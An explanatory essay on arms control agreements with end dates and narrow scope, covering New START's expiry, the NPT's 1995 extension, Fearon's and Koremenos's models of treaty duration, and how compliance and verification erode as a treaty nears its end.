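# Sunset clauses and unregulated adjacent capabilities in narrow arms control agreements

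## What arms control agreements limit, and for how long

New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed (ready-to-use) long-range nuclear warheads. Its limits expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing agreed to replace them (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). The treaty never covered short-range nuclear weapons. The US State Department estimated in 2024 that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads (Congressional Research Service, *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*, 2024), roughly as many as the long-range warheads the treaty let it deploy. The day after the treaty ended, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticised New START for leaving them out.

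Many other arms control agreements expire on a set date, leave related capabilities unregulated, or do both. Parties can plan for the expiry of a limit, and they can shift spending to capabilities the agreement doesn't cover.

### The basic terms

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?* defines arms control roughly as diplomacy in which states agree to limit the development, testing, production, deployment or use of particular weapons. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a lexicon for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reserves the word "disarmament" for measures that cut military capability or abolish a class of weapon. Arms control, by this lexicon's definition, may change the shape of a military force without reducing its overall level. Many treaties combine arms control and disarmament.

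Compliance means keeping to the terms of an agreement as written, so a party can comply with every article and still do things that the other side strongly objects to. Verification is how parties check one another's compliance. A government can verify compliance alone, with satellites and other sensors (treaties call them "national technical means"), or with the other side's cooperation, through inspections and data exchanges. Tulliu and Schmalberger note that states relied mostly on trust before the Second World War.

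A sunset clause ends a restriction, or a whole agreement, on a set date. A narrow agreement limits some weapons or activities and leaves related ones unrestricted. An adjacent capability is an unrestricted weapon or activity that serves some of the same purposes as the restricted ones. For example, short-range nuclear missiles were an adjacent capability under New START, which limited long-range ones. Short-range missiles cannot cross an ocean, but either kind can destroy an airfield in Europe. No treaty limits everything, so calling an agreement narrow is informative only when what it leaves unrestricted can partly substitute for what it limits.

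An agreement can also leave gaps within a category it limits. New START, the US-Russian treaty on strategic offensive arms, counted missile warheads only if they were mounted on deployed missiles, which excluded those in storage. It counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the treaty's expiry, estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers.

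Weapons that nobody had built when the treaty was signed are even harder to limit. If either party thought that a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, New START gave it only the right to raise the question in a joint commission. Russia brought a new heavy missile and a missile-mounted glide vehicle under the treaty, but a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone stayed outside any agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2025).

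### The weapons vocabulary

A warhead is the part of a missile that contains the explosive charge. A launcher holds and fires a missile, and can be an underground silo, a specially adapted truck or a submarine. A ballistic missile uses its engine only early in its flight, then coasts to the target along an arc. A multiple-warhead missile (MIRV) is a ballistic missile that carries several warheads and can send each to a different target, so counting launchers alone can miss a large growth in firepower. A cruise missile flies under power like a small pilotless aircraft and can be launched from the ground, a ship, a submarine or a bomber.

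Strategic nuclear weapons are meant to strike an enemy's nuclear forces, cities and industry at very long range, usually on another continent. Short-range nuclear weapons, which officials call tactical or nonstrategic, are meant for the battlefield. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* notes that analysts draw the line between the two in several ways. The short-range group has at times included mines and artillery shells as well as missiles and bombs. Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an observer cannot tell which kind a missile carries just by seeing it.

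A country can make the material for a nuclear bomb by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to more than 90% in most uranium weapons. Plutonium forms from some of the uranium in a reactor and is then chemically separated from the spent fuel. Both routes have civilian uses in nuclear power, and an agreement can close one while leaving the other open.

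### How long an agreement lasts

The simplest arrangement is a fixed term. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of US and Soviet missile launchers, had a five-year term.

Negotiators can include an option to extend an agreement. New START had an initial term of ten years, and the treaty let the parties extend it by up to five. They used all five in 2021, so keeping the limits legally binding after February 2026 would have required an amendment or a new agreement.

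Under staged expiry, an agreement's restrictions end on different dates, as in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. People who argue about when such a deal ends may each be correctly citing the end date of a different restriction.

Other agreements have unlimited duration but include a clause that lets a party withdraw, usually after notice. The standard example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which a party could leave on six months' notice, so its limits were guaranteed only for the next six months. Fixed-term treaties often have a withdrawal clause too. New START let a party leave on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and each party was the judge of its own interests.

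US–Russian treaties offer mixed evidence on whether an end date shortens a treaty's life. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the INF Treaty both had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew from them in 2002 and 2019, after about three decades each. New START had an end date and remained in force for fifteen years, the longest its terms allowed. Three treaties are far too few to settle the question.

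### Expiry, withdrawal, suspension and breach

An agreement with a sunset clause expires on a date the parties fixed in advance, without any of them having to make an accusation or a decision. A party withdraws when it deliberately leaves under the agreement's terms.

Suspension is less clear-cut. A party stops carrying out some of its obligations but claims to remain a member. Russia did this with New START in February 2023, when it stopped exchanging data but promised to respect the numerical limits. The State Department called the move "legally invalid". The treaty's article on duration provides for extension and withdrawal, but not suspension.

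A breach is a violation of a term that is still in force. Official wording about breaches often falls somewhere between allegation and proof. For example, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department reported that Russia "may have exceeded" New START's warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

The legal position afterwards depends on which of these has happened. A state can add warheads the day after a treaty expires without violating it. It can also keep observing the old limits. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told his parliament on 11 February 2026 that Russia would do so as long as the United States did, but this is a policy that Russia can change without notice.

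### Substitution and cheating

Substitution means moving money or effort from a capability that an agreement limits to an adjacent one that it doesn't. Unlike cheating, which is usually hidden, substitution doesn't breach the agreement. Tulliu and Schmalberger list it among the standard criticisms of arms control, because limits may merely redirect an arms race as countries steer their preparations "towards non-regulated areas".

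Verification can detect cheating, but it doesn't stop a government from switching to weapons the agreement doesn't limit. An inspector who counts the warheads on a missile can catch a government that has mounted too many. If the same government cancels a long-range missile and spends the money on short-range ones, the inspector has no violation to report, though a rival may be just as alarmed. New START allowed the Russian short-range weapons that DiNanno complained about.

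A state may build up a weapon that a treaty does not limit for reasons unrelated to the treaty, so growth in that weapon alone does not show substitution. Showing substitution requires evidence that the limit itself led the state to shift its spending. For example, the Congressional Research Service reports that Russia describes its short-range nuclear weapons as an offset to the superiority of the United States and NATO in conventional forces. Russia would have had that reason without New START.

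### Eight agreements compared

The table gives the main limits and the adjacent capabilities that matter most for comparison. It is not a full account of any of these texts.

| Agreement | Term | What it limited | What it left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then onward until two years after a party gave notice | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
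| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Unlimited; withdrawal on three months' notice | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, NPT (1968) | 25 years from 1970, then unlimited by a decision of 1995; withdrawal on three months' notice | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by states without them | Civilian enrichment and plutonium separation; the size of the five recognised arsenals |
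| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Five years | Launchers for long-range land-based missiles and for submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Warheads per missile, bombers, cruise missiles |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Unlimited; withdrawal on six months' notice | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft |
| Agreed Framework, US–North Korea (1994) | No end date; steps tied to the delivery of two power reactors | The plutonium route | Uranium enrichment, which the freeze did not cover; missiles |
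| New START (2010) | Ten years, with an extension of up to five; withdrawal on three months' notice | Deployed strategic warheads (1,550), deployed missiles and bombers (700), launchers and bombers in all (800) | Short-range nuclear weapons; warheads in storage |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Staged expiry | Uranium enrichment and the plutonium route | Ballistic missiles |

Some agreements in the table do not fit the usual forms of duration. The Washington treaty would have stayed in force past 1936 if no party had given notice to end it. The NPT began with a fixed term, which its members later extended indefinitely without a vote. The Agreed Framework had no end date, and its timetable depended on how quickly two reactors could be built.

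The duration and scope of agreements also vary separately. The INF Treaty had no end date but covered only ground-launched missiles, while SALT I was limited in both duration and scope. Short duration and narrow scope therefore need separate explanations.

### What a count of 128 agreements can tell

Eight famous accords are a poor sample of arms control in general. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden maintains a much larger database. It covers agreements since 1817, and the centre released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. More than 20 teams worked with the data at a two-day online research sprint in April 2026, according to the centre's *AMC Data*.

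In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a paper from that sprint, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. The highest is verified compliance, where an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states claim. Next is demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks. The third is consultation, where parties can raise concerns but have no binding mechanism. Nearly 40% of the agreements, the largest share, are at the lowest level, with no oversight.

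States concluded 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START.

The 40% is a share of agreements, although one of the study's headings presents it as a share of all regulated *weapons*. A minor nineteenth-century accord therefore counts as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The top category, verified compliance, must also be wider than its description, because Wan and colleagues include New START, which had no independent inspectorate. American and Russian inspectors checked each other's bases. Including it may well be sensible, but a reader who takes the definition literally will misunderstand how most US–Russian verification worked. A companion study, the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify*, does separate oversight by the parties from oversight by a third party, and it scores the intensity of verification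 in 31 agreements.

The zero for the 2000s counts only new agreements and does not measure how much inspection took place. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention worked throughout that decade. The Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads, which the United States and Russia signed in 2002, had no inspections of its own, but inspections under the older START I treaty still had seven years to run. The gap may mean that states had become unwilling to accept inspectors. It may also mean, at least in part, that the treaties of the 1990s already covered much of what new ones would have.

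Wan and colleagues prefer a political explanation: verification needs mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability, and that moment has passed. They may be right, but their count doesn't measure trust. They also write that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries "had everything to lose from undetected cheating", which sounds closer to fear than to trust. In another analysis of the same 128 agreements, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) concludes that the binding constraint is domestic politics, meaning whether anyone at home will bear the burden of keeping an agreement going. The Centre acknowledges that the dataset cannot be used to identify who would do so.

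If one dataset supports both explanations, it can't be used to choose between them. A list of concluded agreements also leaves out those that states tried and failed to conclude, and testing what makes verification possible would require both. Sorting the agreements by oversight doesn't show how many of the 128 had sunset clauses, or whether those agreements fared worse than the rest.

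## Why states agree to an end date

Most treaties have an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016), reports on her random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published register of treaties. Finite terms are typical in the sample, appearing in just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones.

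A common view among scholars of international relations, that a state makes its promises credible by restricting its own future choices, does not fully explain these figures. If credibility were the only consideration, a government that meant to keep its promises would sign permanently. Such governments often don't, partly because of the bargaining that precedes a treaty and partly because of what the parties don't yet know when they sign.

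### A longer deal is worth a longer fight

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) set out to correct a standard result in the theory of cooperation. The theory models two states in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each does best in the short run by cheating while the other complies, but both do better if both comply than if both cheat. They comply because cheating today would end cooperation tomorrow. This threat is a stronger deterrent when states care more about the future, so a longer future should produce more cooperation.

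Fearon accepts all of this and adds a step before it. Negotiators can write any treaty in many ways, and states have to settle on one version before they can enforce it. His model starts with a bargaining phase, in which two states choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one. They hold out until one gives in, and both go without the benefits of an agreement while they wait. They then enter an enforcement phase, where they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose.

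Enforcement works much as it does in the older theory. A deal is more likely to hold when states discount the future less, can detect cheating sooner, gain less from cheating, and would lose more without a deal. Between two equally powerful states, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one because the state that gets less has more reason to renege.

The bargaining phase is where a long future does damage. Suppose that a state gets x a year from its favourite deal and y a year from the other one, and that it discounts future payoffs at a rate r. If the deal lasts for ever, winning the argument is worth (x − y)/r today. As r falls towards zero, so that the next decade counts for nearly as much as this year, the prize grows without limit. Waiting also becomes cheaper, since agreement next year is nearly as good as agreement now. So both states hold out for longer. In the cases where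 the model produces any delay, the average wait is

(x − y) / ( r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)] ),

where c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal.

In Fearon's example, the prize is worth 1 a year, each side bears costs of 5 a year, and the discount rate is 10%. The average wait is then one year, and the states have about a 63% chance of settling within that year. Using a discount rate of 5% in the same formula doubles the average wait to two years and lowers the chance of a deal in the first year to about 39%. Fearon also works through a version in which neither state knows how much the stalemate is hurting the other. Holding out then also serves as proof of strength, and the wait still lengthens as the discount rate falls.

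An end date reduces the value of winning the argument over terms. If the deal lasts only T years, winning is worth (x − y)(1 − e^(−rT))/r. At a 5% discount rate, one unit a year is worth 20 today if it continues forever and just under 8 if it stops after ten years. A government therefore has less reason to sit through years of stalemate over a ten-year deal than over a permanent one. Fearon concludes more generally that states settle sooner, on average, when they have less time to enjoy the gains.

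His finite horizon differs somewhat from a sunset clause, though. In his model, the gains from cooperating disappear at some date, as they do when central banks have finished propping up a currency. When an arms treaty expires, the weapons and the reason for limiting them remain, so the parties have the same dispute again. If they expect the old treaty's terms to be the starting point for the new one, they will fight harder over the old one than the arithmetic implies. An end date probably lowers the stakes, but by less than the drop from 20 to 8.

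The model also allows only two possible deals, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. In the usual models, bargainers who can choose a deal in between, and who know what each other stands to gain, agree at once whatever the discount rate. If they have private information, delay may or may not grow as they become more patient, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer.

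Fearon relies instead on evidence from the Cold War. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued in a memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as clear evidence of holding out, since both superpowers expected to face each other for decades and the arms race was expensive, yet they didn't settle. The memo is consistent with his reading, but it isn't enough to rule out a simpler one by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, to whom Fearon is responding. Evangelista argues that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could have got from Moscow.

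*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tests this more directly, using a random sample of agreements from different issue areas. Agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as agreements that had one or that states expected to be short-lived for some other reason. The difference is in the direction Fearon predicted. But negotiators don't choose end dates at random, so some of the gap may come from the subject matter. A deal to ship surplus cotton, for example, is both temporary and easy to write, while a border settlement is neither. The paper recommends including an end date when negotiators care more about speed than durability, but this is good advice only if the end date itself speeds up negotiation.

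### What the parties don't know yet

In Fearon's basic model, states know exactly what each deal will bring them. Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) instead assumes that they can't foresee how an agreement will divide the gains and find out only by living under it. The less certain the division, the more they benefit from a limited term followed by renegotiation. Noise, meaning fluctuations unrelated to the agreement, reduces this benefit. If noise swamps the agreement's own effects, the parties learn very little from ten years of experience, and renegotiating may not be worth the effort.

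*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) also considers the parties' attitude to risk. It predicts that states will choose finite terms more often when they are more uncertain and more risk-averse, and less often when finite terms are more burdensome for them.

In a simple example, states A and B are considering a cap on long-range missiles. The cap would be worth 3 units a year to each state for the first ten years. From year 11 on, a new weapon will make the cap worth 6 units a year to one state and −4 to the other, but nobody knows in advance which state will gain. Both governments look thirty years ahead and, for simplicity, ignore discounting.

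| | Lucky state | Unlucky state |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap | 30 + 120 = 150 | 30 − 80 = −50 |
| Ten-year cap, then no deal | 30 | 30 |
| Ten-year cap, then new terms | 30 + 20 = 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 |

The permanent cap gives each government an even chance of gaining 150 or losing 50. That is worth 50 on average, so a government that cared only about averages would sign it. But suppose each government weighs a loss of security four times as heavily as a gain of the same size. The possible loss of 50 then counts as 200, which outweighs the possible gain of 150, and both governments refuse.

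Both states will accept the ten-year cap, which gives each of them a certain 30 units. In year ten they learn which state is unlucky. The lucky state would like to keep the old terms, but its partner won't renew on terms that leave it worse off. Since the cap still produces a combined 6 − 4 = 2 units a year, they can rewrite it so that each gets 1. Over thirty years each state ends up with 50 units, the same as the average under the permanent cap, but without the risk.

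The example makes end dates look better than they are, because it assumes that the new weapon arrives on schedule, that negotiating takes no effort, that the parties can adjust the terms without losing any of the gains, and that the lucky state gives way. By Fearon's logic, year ten could be a terrible time to negotiate, because each side now knows exactly what it is holding out for. The states no longer fear a bad surprise, but they may fight over how to divide the gains instead.

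The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave exporting countries quotas to prop up the price, was successfully renegotiated several times. As Koremenos (2019) describes in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant shares, while African countries whose production was growing fast wanted a flexible arrangement. She argues that a permanent division would have been intractable. With a limited term, every party had reason to keep to the deal until it ran out, and the members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the 1962 and 1983 agreements. The cooperation outlasted each individual agreement, and Koremenos thinks the thing to measure is how long cooperation lasts.

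She also doubts that the United States would have joined a permanent coffee cartel. It disliked cartels on principle but feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck Latin American economies during the Cold War. A limited term let it take part for as long as that fear lasted.

### The evidence from treaty samples

The 234 agreements in Koremenos's sample cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. They date from 1925 to 2004, with more than two-thirds concluded between 1970 and 1999. One group of coders judged what problems the parties faced, and a separate group recorded each agreement's design, including its duration. This separation reduces the risk of bias, because a coder who knew that an agreement had a ten-year term might look for uncertainty to explain it. To rate uncertainty as high, coders had to argue either that shocks could shift the gains substantially over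 time or that nobody could be confident how the agreement would work in practice. They rated it high for 60% of the agreements.

Koremenos reports that statistical tests on the sample strongly support her hypothesis that, other things equal, high uncertainty is associated with finite terms. Her 2019 essay also breaks down the 76 agreements in which the United States took part. Executive agreements, which a president can conclude without a two-thirds vote of the Senate, were far more likely than treaties to involve high uncertainty and to be finite. This supports her theory only indirectly, because it compares two legal forms rather than uncertain and predictable agreements.

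Her strongest claim goes further than such a sample can. *(Re)discovering the continent* has it that, when uncertainty is high, a finite term is a "necessary condition" for an agreement to exist at all. The same sentence continues that without one states "often" find cooperation too risky, which is a weaker claim and easier to believe. Like the Uppsala database, her sample leaves out failed negotiations, so it can't show whether any collapsed for lack of an end date. (The book devotes an appendix to this selection problem.)

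It's also unclear how much of the result carries over to weapons. Koremenos notes that her sample includes almost all the major arms control agreements, but it also includes coffee quotas, tax treaties and investment deals. The pattern could be strong across the whole sample but weak in arms control.

### The NPT's 25 years

Koremenos's main case from arms control is the NPT, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. A 1965 US draft had an indefinite duration, and the Soviet draft of 1967 specified an "unlimited" one. According to the first chapter of *Networked Nonproliferation*, America's European allies demanded a limit because they worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies.

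A treaty like the NPT ends up governing much of a technology, so in the 1960s a country with a young nuclear industry reasonably worried that it might lose out on the technology by signing. Koremenos describes long, hard bargaining over duration between the two superpowers and the states without nuclear weapons, until the superpowers compromised.

The compromise, in Article X of the treaty, required the parties to hold a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force and decide by majority whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. This sunset clause is unusual because every option it lists continues the treaty. A member that wanted the treaty to end could be outvoted, and its only remaining option would be to withdraw. The parties also met every five years to review how the treaty was working, so they had held four review conferences by 1995.

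The 1995 conference made the treaty permanent as part of a package. The parties also adopted a decision to strengthen the reviews, with preparatory meetings in the years before each one. A second decision set out principles and objectives: a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals. A separate resolution called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, which mattered most to the Arab states because Israel had not joined the NPT.

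In 1995 the nuclear powers got a legally binding, indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave mostly political promises in return. A comprehensive test ban opened for signature in 1996 but had not entered into force by 2025. States had also not concluded a treaty on fissile material or created a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction by then. If the parties had instead extended the treaty for another 25 years, the states without nuclear weapons could have bargained again in 2020.

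The theory explains the 1960s well. States that were unsure what burdens the treaty would impose on them refused permanence and accepted a long trial period. The theory explains 1995 less well. In the learning model, parties renegotiate the terms once they know how the gains are distributed, as the coffee exporters did with their quotas. The NPT's members instead made the treaty permanent without changing its text. Two explanations fit this outcome. The members may have learned that the original terms suited them, or the nuclear powers, with the Cold War over, may have had enough influence to get permanence in return for modest concessions.

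### A limit that applied for one day

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is an extreme example of a short-term commitment. The United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic nuclear warheads by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was to expire. It set no interim limits, so either country could have kept as many warheads as it liked until that day and exceeded the limit again the day after.

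In Fearon's model, a term this short gives states almost no reason to hold out for a better deal, and the talks were quick. President George W. Bush announced the American cuts in November 2001 and signed the treaty with Vladimir Putin the following May. But the talks may also have been quick because, in Fearon's theory, states that don't expect to enforce an agreement have little reason to bargain seriously over it and may sign something vague for political purposes. Both governments already wanted smaller arsenals, so an agreement that required little else was easy to reach. The limit never applied, even for its one day, because New START replaced the treaty in February 2011.

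The Moscow Treaty shows why the speed of signing is a poor measure of an end date's value. Negotiators can lower the stakes until agreement is easy, but the resulting treaty may then achieve very little.

### The case for permanence

One argument for permanent limits is that temporary deals tend to attract temporary concessions. Under a ten-year treaty, a state can put missiles in storage and bring them back when the treaty expires. It will hesitate to dismantle a plutonium plant or break up a production line, because that loss would last long after its rival is free again. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents a model of economic agreements in which the possibility that a country will leave similarly reduces the best initial degree of cooperation. The model is about exit in general, not fixed end dates or weapons, but the reasoning transfers fairly well.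 In the same model, though, it is never optimal to remove every chance of exit.

Planning is another argument. Missile submarines take years to build and then serve for decades, so a ten-year limit covers only part of the life of one. A navy has to prepare for the years afterwards, whatever its government intends. A permanent limit gives the government grounds to cancel the submarine. (Game theorists add that cooperation can unravel as a known last day approaches, a result to which Fearon attaches little practical importance.)

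Some scholars of international law, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, hold that states comply largely because years of discussion within a treaty persuade them that compliance is proper. On that view an end date is self-defeating, since it is hard to present a ban as a matter of principle if it lapses in ten years. Koremenos argues instead that where a state would gain by cheating, norms are not enough, and the treaty needs a way to settle disputes or punish violations. She adds that states can make a treaty permanent by keeping its terms vague. In her 2019 essay she suggests that the temporary coffee agreements required more of the United States than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did.

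The strongest objection is that permanent arms treaties, like the INF Treaty, usually have a withdrawal clause. (Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members of a treaty with no clause on ending or leaving it are presumed to have no right to withdraw.) If the permanent missile cap let either state leave on three months' notice, the unlucky state would leave soon after year ten instead of bearing two decades of losses. Both governments could then sign the permanent cap, because its worst outcome would be close to that of the ten-year cap.

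North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, less than eight years after the members made the treaty permanent. Lawyers still argue over whether other members could follow. An analysis on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, considers whether Germany could leave under Article X. One reading of the commitments Germany made at reunification would allow withdrawal, but on a stricter reading, Germany renounced nuclear weapons in a way that effectively rules it out.

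An end date and a withdrawal clause require different governments to act. When a treaty is about to expire, the government that wants to keep the limits has to win a new agreement, and a rival can end them by doing nothing. Under a permanent treaty, a government that wants to leave has to announce it, usually give reasons, and take the blame. If the treaty has many members, the others remain bound. The 1995 decision to extend the NPT indefinitely left every member as free to withdraw as before, but members could no longer wait for a date when the others would have to agree to continue the treaty.

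## Compliance and inspection as a treaty nears its end

As a treaty's end date approaches, the parties have less to lose by cheating. Some game theory implies that a known end date can even prevent cooperation from the start. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game in Fearon's model, a state that cheats in the last round has no future cooperation to lose, so both states cheat. Because both expect this, complying in the round before earns them nothing, and they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the two states never cooperate, even if both would gain from ten years of compliance.

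### How much hope of renewal is enough

Let T be what a state gets in one round by cheating while the other complies, R what each gets when both comply, and P what each gets when both cheat, with T greater than R and R greater than P. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. Suppose also that once either state cheats, neither complies again. Without an end date, a cheat gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round, so compliance pays if

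δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a state complies if it values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now.

Now suppose the treaty expires once. If nobody has seen a violation by then, the parties renew it for good with probability p. Otherwise both get 1 in every round from then on. A state that cheats in the last round gains 2 immediately. It also gives up a chance, p, of getting 2 more in every later round, which is worth 2pδ/(1 − δ) today. Compliance in the last round therefore requires

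p ≥ (1 − δ) / δ.

At δ = 0.9 the required chance of renewal is 0.11, and at δ = 0.6 it is 0.67. The required chance equals the discount rate per round, so a government that discounts the future by 5% a round will comply if the chance of renewal is at least 5%. A δ of 0.6 could describe either an extremely impatient government or a fairly patient one that expects to cheat for five years before anyone responds, since a yearly factor of 0.9 compounds to about 0.6 over five years.

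A modest chance of renewal can thus be enough to stop the unravelling. If the chance is too small, compliance collapses in every round. At δ = 0.6 and p = 0.5, for example, both states expect cheating in the last round, which rules out renewal, so they also cheat in every earlier round.

### Where arms control differs from the game

This calculation assumes that each side always detects the other's cheating. If a state detects cheating in the last round only with probability q, the condition becomes pq ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, a detection probability of one half doubles the required chance of renewal to 0.22. At δ = 0.6, even certain renewal won't deter cheating unless the probability of detection is at least two-thirds. Losing inspectors late in a treaty's life could therefore do more harm than losing them early, if satellites can't replace them.

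Weapons also take time to deploy, which makes late cheating less attractive. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, but would need months to load its submarines fully and perhaps several years to change the warheads on every land-based missile. If Russia secretly began reloading land-based missiles a year before a treaty expired, it would risk exposure for a one-year head start. In the model, T would then be only slightly above R. Lowering T from 5 to 3.5 cuts the required chance of renewal by three quarters, to 0.03 at δ = 0.9 and 0.17 at δ = 0.6.

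A government can also prepare for a treaty's expiry without violating it. To comply with New START, the US Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines. The Federation of American Scientists notes that in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening them. The money was for work after 1 March 2026, and the treaty expired on 5 February of that year.

A government that cheats on one treaty may also find it harder to negotiate others, but that deters cheating only if the government still wants other agreements with the same countries.

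The game also assumes that both sides prefer mutual limits to none. If one government has come to prefer no limits, its rival can't win renewal by complying.

### New START's first ten years

New START is a useful test because after 2021 both parties knew that it would end on 5 February 2026 and that its terms allowed no second extension.

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force the following February. Each country had seven years to reduce its arsenal to 1,550 deployed warheads and meet the treaty's other limits. One of these, a cap on each side's total of 800 launchers and bombers, was meant to prevent either side from keeping spare launchers for a quick expansion. The United States met the limits in September 2017 and Russia in February 2018, according to *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, a factbox from the Russian state news agency TASS.

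Besides inspecting each other's bases, the two governments exchanged data on their forces and notified each other of changes, sending more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's lifetime, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). They also exchanged telemetry, the technical data a missile transmits during a test flight. Inspections were particularly useful for checking warheads, because satellite images can show a silo but not the number of warheads inside a missile.

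The parties were already arguing about compliance in 2018. Washington had stopped counting 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers because it had converted them to non-nuclear use. Russia's Foreign Ministry rejected the conversions and claimed that the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) by Sputnik, another Russian state outlet. Congress later provided money to reopen submarine tubes, which suggests that Russia was right to doubt that the conversions were permanent.

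New START first came close to expiry in February 2021. In the last months of 2020, the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. After taking office, Joe Biden agreed to the full five-year extension on 3 February, two days before the deadline. Washington had tried to use the deadline as leverage, which is a bargaining problem rather than cheating. The United States has found Russia in noncompliance only since 2022, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms control advocacy group.

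After the 2021 extension, p in the model stood for the chance of negotiating a successor, which was probably much lower than the chance of extending an existing treaty.

### Inspections stop, then the data

Both governments suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and inspections never resumed. In August 2022, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors, and blamed the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. According to TASS, Moscow argued that flight bans, visa problems and payment difficulties kept its inspectors out of the United States and so gave the Americans an advantage.

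In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia couldn't admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly sought a Russian defeat in Ukraine, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* recounts. For Russia to resume, the United States would have to end its support for Ukraine, and arms control talks would have to include Britain and France.

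A senior Russian diplomat said in March 2023 that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States retaliated in June by withholding telemetry and some notifications, including those on missile and launcher locations (Reuters, 2023, *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data*). At almost the same time, the Biden administration offered to hold talks without conditions on a future arms control framework (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, rejected "compartmentalization", meaning discussing nuclear weapons separately from the two countries' other disputes.

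### What the United States could still tell

When the US Senate approved New START, it required the president to report every year on whether Russia was complying. Judging compliance became much harder without inspections or Russian data. Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the treaty limit, on 540 missiles and bombers.

In its report for 2024, the State Department wrote that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit. It said Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small amount, but stated with "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the finding of a possible excess relied on national technical means (American sensors and intelligence), which could apparently rule out a large violation but not determine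 whether a small one had occurred.

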